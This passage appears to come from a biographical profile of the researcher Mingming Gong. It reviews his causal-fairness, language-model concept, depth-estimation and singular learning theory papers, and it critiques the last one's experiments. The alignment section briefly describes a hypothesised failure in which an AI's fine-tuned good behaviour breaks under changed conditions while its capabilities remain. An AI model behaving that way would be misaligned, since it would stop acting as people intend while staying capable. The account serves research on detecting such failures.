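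The main limitation is the assumption that there are no hidden common causes and that the way the sample was selected does not distort the relations. If struggling students of one sex were more likely to drop mathematics, for example, the records of those who stayed could give a misleading graph. Zuo lists a 2024 follow-up with Wei and Gong that treats a related definition, interventional fairness, as a constrained optimization problem.

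### Concepts in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Yet human concepts often correspond to directions in the list of numbers that the model uses to represent a text. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is close to the step from "king" to "queen". Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. The second author is Dong Gong of the University of New South Wales, and Mingming Gong is the seventh of nine.

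The theory assumes that hidden concepts generate both the context x and the next token, that the two are independent once the concepts are known, and that training has made the model's predictions exactly right. The theorem is then

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b

where f(x) is the representation in the model's last layer and log p(c | x) lists the log-probability of every combination of concepts given the context. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for all contexts.

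For example, suppose the only concept is language, and the context makes French 90% likely and English 10%. If "chien" is 0.1% of French words and "dog" is 0.2% of English ones, "chien" is 4.5 times as likely as "dog" to come next, because (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.002) = 4.5. The log of this ratio is the log-odds of French plus a constant. The last layer of a language model computes the log-odds of two tokens as a weighted sum of the numbers in f(x), so if its predictions are right, some weighted sum of those numbers must equal the log-odds of French plus a constant. With enough sufficiently different tokens, one can solve for all of f(x).

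Most words reveal the concepts behind them less clearly, so the general formula has a remainder. To make it vanish, the authors assume that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. They also assume that replacing one of the tokens used in the calculation with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts, whether or not the context is known. They admit that this is hard to verify for real text.

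The assumption has a more serious problem. If replacing one token with another barely changes the probability of any combination of concepts in a given context, then by Bayes' rule the relative odds of the two tokens are almost the same under every combination, and so hardly depend on the context. But the proof recovers f(x) from those odds, so f(x) would hardly vary either, leaving the theorem little variation to explain. "Chien" and "dog" clearly violate the assumption, since they imply different languages. The paper informally describes part of the assumption as applying only to relevant combinations of concepts, which might avoid the problem, but the proof applies it to all of them. The theorem is a plausible account of why concepts might be linear, but it doesn't establish that they are in real models.

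Nobody has a complete list of the concepts behind real text, so Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theorem instead. They took 27 concepts with pairs of words for each, such as "actor" and "actress" for gender. For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences between paired words and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. The gender classifier should line up with the gender direction and not with the other 26. Models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families roughly showed this pattern. The result fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a classifier that separates two groups usually points from one towards the other anyway, and unrelated directions among thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Also, more than half of the concepts were grammatical, such as plurals and past tenses.

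The authors also used the theory to grade sparse autoencoders, programs that try to split a representation into features with one meaning each. A good feature should rise and fall with the classifier's probability for its concept. On the largest Pythia model tested, four types of autoencoder had average correlations between 0.70 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. The authors' own design scored highest, but its lead of 0.009 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

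The theory's main limitation is that it covers only the last layer. Earlier studies often found concepts in the middle layers, and in some cases the linear pattern had faded or changed by the last one.

### Computer vision

Much of Gong's work has little to do with causality. Of the 128 papers in ML Anthology's list, 33 appeared at computer vision conferences, on subjects from lane detection to filling in missing parts of videos. One example is the depth-estimation method that won a prize in 2018. Many different arrangements of objects could produce the same photograph, and distant objects are especially hard to place. *Deep Ordinal Regression Network for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Fu, Gong and colleagues, 2018) therefore divides the range of depths into intervals that widen with distance. Four intervals between 1 and 81 metres, for example, would have boundaries at 3, 9 and 27 metres.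 For each pixel, the network estimates whether the depth exceeds each boundary, and the number of boundaries exceeded gives the interval. Training penalises large errors more than small ones, without letting distant objects dominate. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, the average relative error was 8.8%, compared with 14.2% for the official baseline. Other researchers have reused the design, for instance in *Panoptic-Depth Color Map for Combination of Depth and Image Segmentation* (2023).

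### Main collaborators

ML Anthology's list, as of July 2026, also shows Gong's most frequent collaborators. The list omits many works in Melbourne's directory, and a paper written with several of these collaborators counts once for each of them.

| Collaborator | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Kun Zhang | 52 | Causal discovery, domain adaptation |
| Tongliang Liu | 44 | Learning from wrongly labelled data, computer vision |
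| Dacheng Tao | 24 | Domain adaptation, computer vision |
| Bo Han | 22 | Learning from wrongly labelled data, resistance to adversarial inputs |
| Biwei Huang | 18 | Causal discovery, hidden causal variables |
| Kayhan Batmanghelich | 9 | Image generation and translation, depth estimation |

Gong worked with Zhang from the 2015 papers to 2026, and did most of the causal work with him. Huang is a co-author of the 2018 and 2020 adaptation papers, causal-learn and the language-model paper. Of the 18 papers in the list that Gong and Huang wrote together, 13 also include Zhang.

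Liu co-wrote 19 of the 22 papers that Han has written with Gong. Many of these papers are about training on data in which some labels are wrong, as often happens when people label images cheaply or in a hurry. A 2021 paper by Gong, Liu, Han and Zhang applies a causal model to this problem.

Tao and Gong published 19 of their 24 joint papers by 2020. Batmanghelich's papers with Gong began during the Pittsburgh fellowship and include the depth-estimation paper and the image-translation work from 2019. They continued after Gong left, most recently in 2023 with a paper on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

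## The 2020 singular learning theory paper and AI alignment

Gong has co-written one paper with a link to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei et al., 2020) is about neural networks, whose weights are not identifiable from any amount of data. The paper argues that this is an advantage because it helps explain how very large networks can still predict well on new data.

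Gong is the third of six authors, all then at Melbourne's School of Mathematics and Statistics. They wrote the paper to introduce deep learning researchers to singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed over the previous two decades. Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2022) published a journal version under the same title, online in 2022 and in an issue dated 2023. Gong's early-career grant supported his contribution, which neither version describes.

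### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. This matrix measures how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, and it is positive definite when they respond to a small change in any direction. A straight-line fit is regular because any change to the slope or intercept gives a different line. A model that fails either condition is singular.

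Neural networks fail both. For example, a network with one hidden unit might compute *q* × ReLU(*wx*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With *w* = 2 and *q* = 3, the output is 6*x* for positive *x*. Any other positive pair whose product is 6, such as *w* = 1 and *q* = 6, gives the same output, so the best weights form a curve instead of a single point.

This matters because much of standard statistics assumes that, with enough data, the plausible parameter values form a Gaussian distribution around one best point. The Laplace approximation, for example, estimates the width of that distribution from the curvature of the error at its lowest point. The error has no curvature along the curve of best weights, so the calculation amounts to dividing by zero. Murfet and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has this problem unless all the weights into its hidden units are zero.

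Rescaling alone would be a technicality, but in AXRP's 2024 podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet says the theory is interesting because some solutions have more freedom than others. For instance, a network with five hidden units can switch two of them off if the task needs only three, and many of those two units' weights can then change without any effect.

### The real log canonical threshold

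The theory measures this freedom with a number, λ, called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Let K(*w*) be the distance between the true distribution and the network's predictions with weights *w*. For the networks in the paper, it is half the average squared difference between the network's output and the true function. Now take all the weights for which K(*w*) is less than some small number *t*, and call their total volume V(*t*). As *t* shrinks,

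V(*t*) ≈ *c* *t*^λ

for some constant *c*. (In some models there is also a logarithmic factor, which the authors assume away.) Here are three examples with two parameters that range over a square:

| K | Nearly optimal region | λ | Shrinkage when *t* falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | Disc of radius √*t* | 1 | 100-fold |
| *w*₁² | Strip of width 2√*t* | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| *w*₁⁴ | Strip of width 2*t*^(1/4) | 1/4 | About 3-fold |

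The first model is regular, so its λ is half the number of parameters. In the second, only one parameter matters, and λ falls to 1/2. The third has an even lower λ because K barely rises as *w*₁ moves away from zero. When the model can match the true distribution exactly, λ is at most half the parameter count, so the paper treats 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

Curvature doesn't affect λ. If K is 100*w*₁² instead of *w*₁², the strip is ten times narrower, but its width still shrinks in proportion to √*t*. Murfet and colleagues argue that the number of directions in which K rises matters more for performance on new data than how gently the error curves. Many researchers had linked good performance to "flat" minima, where the error curves gently.

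λ can be used to predict the error on new data. A Bayesian prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their probability given the data. After *n* examples, its average error is about λ/*n*. A prediction from a single best set of weights has an error of about C/*n*. C equals λ in a regular model but is generally larger in a singular one, so averaging should give a smaller error there.

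The other use is to choose between models. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score, penalizes a model with *d* parameters by (*d*/2) log *n*. For a network with a million weights and a million examples, the penalty is about 6.9 million, so a large network would almost never score best. But the criterion's derivation relies on the Laplace approximation. Watanabe showed that the correct penalty is λ log *n*, which would be about 14,000 if λ were 1,000.

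### Averaging over the final layers

The first experiment tests whether averaging helps even when it covers only part of a network. The authors trained small networks in the usual way and froze the early layers. They then drew 1,000 samples of the last layer, or of the last two (18 weights), using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which explores the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its probability. The data came from a network of the same design with random weights, so the authors could measure the error against the truth. They used 30 training sets of each size and estimated the slope of the error against 1/*n*. A lower slope is better:

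| Early hidden layers | Function between last two layers | Last two layers sampled | Last layer sampled | Single estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | 3.12 | 3.15 | 5.34 |
| 5 | ReLU | 0.84 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| 1 | None | 9.71 | 6.41 | 10.71 |
| 5 | None | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Sampling beat the single estimate every time. The authors had expected sampling two layers to work better than sampling one, but it did much worse in the third network, perhaps because the sampler worked poorly on the singular model. Sampling also helped when the original training used small random batches, as is usual in practice. With this training, one early layer and ReLU, the slope was 10.7 for last-layer sampling and 35.6 for the single estimate.

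These results fit the theory, but they don't test the λ/*n* formula, which is about averaging over every weight. Wei and colleagues say that, as far as they know, experiments had confirmed the formula only for reduced rank regression, a much simpler model.

The Laplace approximation performed very badly. It broke down numerically on two layers, and on the last layer alone its slopes were between 1,121 and 2,155. The authors take this as confirmation that the approximation is unsuitable for neural networks, but the last-layer result can't show that. Once the earlier layers are frozen, fitting the last layer is ordinary linear regression. With the Gaussian noise and prior used here, the posterior is exactly Gaussian. The authors had expected the Laplace approximation to be sound in this case, and it should have given almost the same answer as sampling. Slopes hundreds of times higher suggest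 a mistake in the code or a numerical problem.

### Estimates of λ

The second experiment tested the prediction that λ is higher when the true function is more complicated. Each true function was flat in the middle of a square and rose beyond three, four or five straight folds, with one hidden unit needed for each fold. The model always had five hidden units and 21 parameters, so λ would be 10.5 if the model were regular.

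To estimate λ, the authors sampled weights at several "temperatures". A higher temperature lets the sampler move further from the best weights, and according to the theory, the total error rises with temperature at a rate proportional to λ. Strictly, λ is not defined for ReLU networks because K isn't smooth enough, so the authors repeated the experiment with SiLU, a smooth function that closely resembles ReLU.

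| Folds in the true function | Estimate with ReLU | Estimate with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.556 |

The estimates rise as predicted, but only by about 0.03. They are averages over three training sets, and in five of the six cases the standard deviation was between 0.02 and 0.03.

The values are also far too low. With five folds, the best weights can vary in five directions without changing the function, one for rescaling each unit. If K were quadratic in all 16 remaining directions, λ would be 8. The estimate was less than a tenth of this, so the authors conclude that K is not quadratic near the best weights.

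But K is quadratic there. Each unit adds a tilted plane on one side of its own fold. Small changes to the unit's weights can alter the plane's height and its slope in two directions. Changes at the other folds can't cancel these three independent changes, because the folds lie along different lines. Five units give 15 independent changes, and the network's constant term adds one more. K is half the average squared change in the output, so it is quadratic in all 16 directions and λ is 8. The same reasoning gives 5 for three folds and 6.5 for four, because the network can switch off the spare units. The prediction is therefore right, and the true rise is about 100 times larger than the estimated one.

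The sampler probably spent most of its time on networks that were almost constant. For a constant function only the height matters, so λ is 1/2, which is close to all six estimates. At the temperatures used, each example counted for only about a tenth of its normal weight, and the noise was larger than the variation in the true function. A thousand examples may have been too few to favor the true function despite its extra complexity.

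The journal version keeps the conclusion and misprints the regular value as 10.75. Wei and colleagues add that the estimation method had recovered the correct λ in a small reduced rank regression. That result supports the method in general but not its use with so little data on this network.

### Uptake in alignment research

The 2020 paper lists three open problems. The theory describes Bayesian learning, but developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Nobody could estimate λ for a modern network. The standard results also assume that some setting of the weights matches the truth exactly, which is unrealistic for real data.

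The paper doesn't mention alignment. Murfet said on AXRP that the connection began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to ask whether the theory was relevant to it. Murfet first answered no, but took the problem more seriously after reading more about it and watching AI improve with scale. By mid-2023 Murfet, Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of Murfet's students were working on "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms in a network during training.

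Liam Carroll, who wrote a master's thesis on the theory under Murfet in 2021, helped spread it. Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* describes a series of explanatory posts on the forum LessWrong, timed for the first workshop on the theory and alignment. It also describes a talk at a summit on the subject in June 2023.

Murfet's case for singular learning theory's relevance starts with how developers try to align AI systems. They mostly change the data the systems learn from, for example by fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour. But some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain a great deal of the world, and a network may learn them more deeply than the behaviour its developers add. If conditions change, the added behaviour might fail first, leaving a system that is still capable but no longer does what people want. Murfet credits the core of this argument to the alignment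 researcher Nate Soares. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, replied that it wasn't obvious how the theory would address the problem.

The researchers hope to detect when important structure forms. The theory predicts that in Bayesian learning this can happen suddenly. Suppose one solution has λ = 5, and a more complex one has λ = 20 but an error that is lower by 0.01 per example. The complex solution gains 0.01*n* from its accuracy and loses 15 log *n* for its complexity. With 1,000 examples the simple solution is strongly favored, but after a little over 14,000 the complex one is.

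To look for such changes in real networks, researchers need λ for the solution a network has reached. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines a version of λ for this purpose and gives a way to estimate it in large networks, which was one of the open problems from 2020. The method samples weights close to the trained ones and measures how much the error rises. If many nearby weights work almost as well, the coefficient is low.

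Murfet and collaborators then studied language models with about three million parameters and found that training went through four or five stages, most of them hard to see from the error alone. This is evidence that the approach can find something useful, but the models were tiny even by 2024 standards. Murfet said at the time that it was unclear whether the same would hold for very large models, and that nobody had rigorously justified applying a theory of Bayesian learning to ordinary training.

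By June 2026, Shirodkar and Narayanan were calling the local learning coefficient the standard estimator of λ in *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026). In *Dead Directions* (2026), Shirodkar describes several offshoots. One measures the coefficient for part of a network or for one kind of data. Another, the study of "susceptibilities", measures how different parts of the network respond to small changes in the data. A third traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. Shirodkar also proposes a way to calculate λ without sampling, but its guarantees don't cover the standard version of Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

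Mathematicians are also studying why learning might favour simple solutions. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) study networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power. They prove that, if the power is high enough, the most singular weights are exactly those where some unit is inactive or duplicates another, so that a smaller network could compute the same function. They cite the 2020 paper, and their result fits its claim that simpler functions correspond to more singular solutions. But the theorem is a long way from practical networks, since even with one hidden layer and no layer wider than five units, it requires a power above 180.

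### Gong's later work and views on AI risk

Gong does not seem to have co-authored any later work on singular learning theory. Wei's web page for the paper lists five related papers, including a 2023 study of how a small network learns in stages, but the ones co-written with Gong are about causal fairness. The 2020 paper doesn't discuss AI risk, so his work on it is not evidence that he holds a view on the subject. A general web search found no AI safety statements, interviews or open letters naming Gong.
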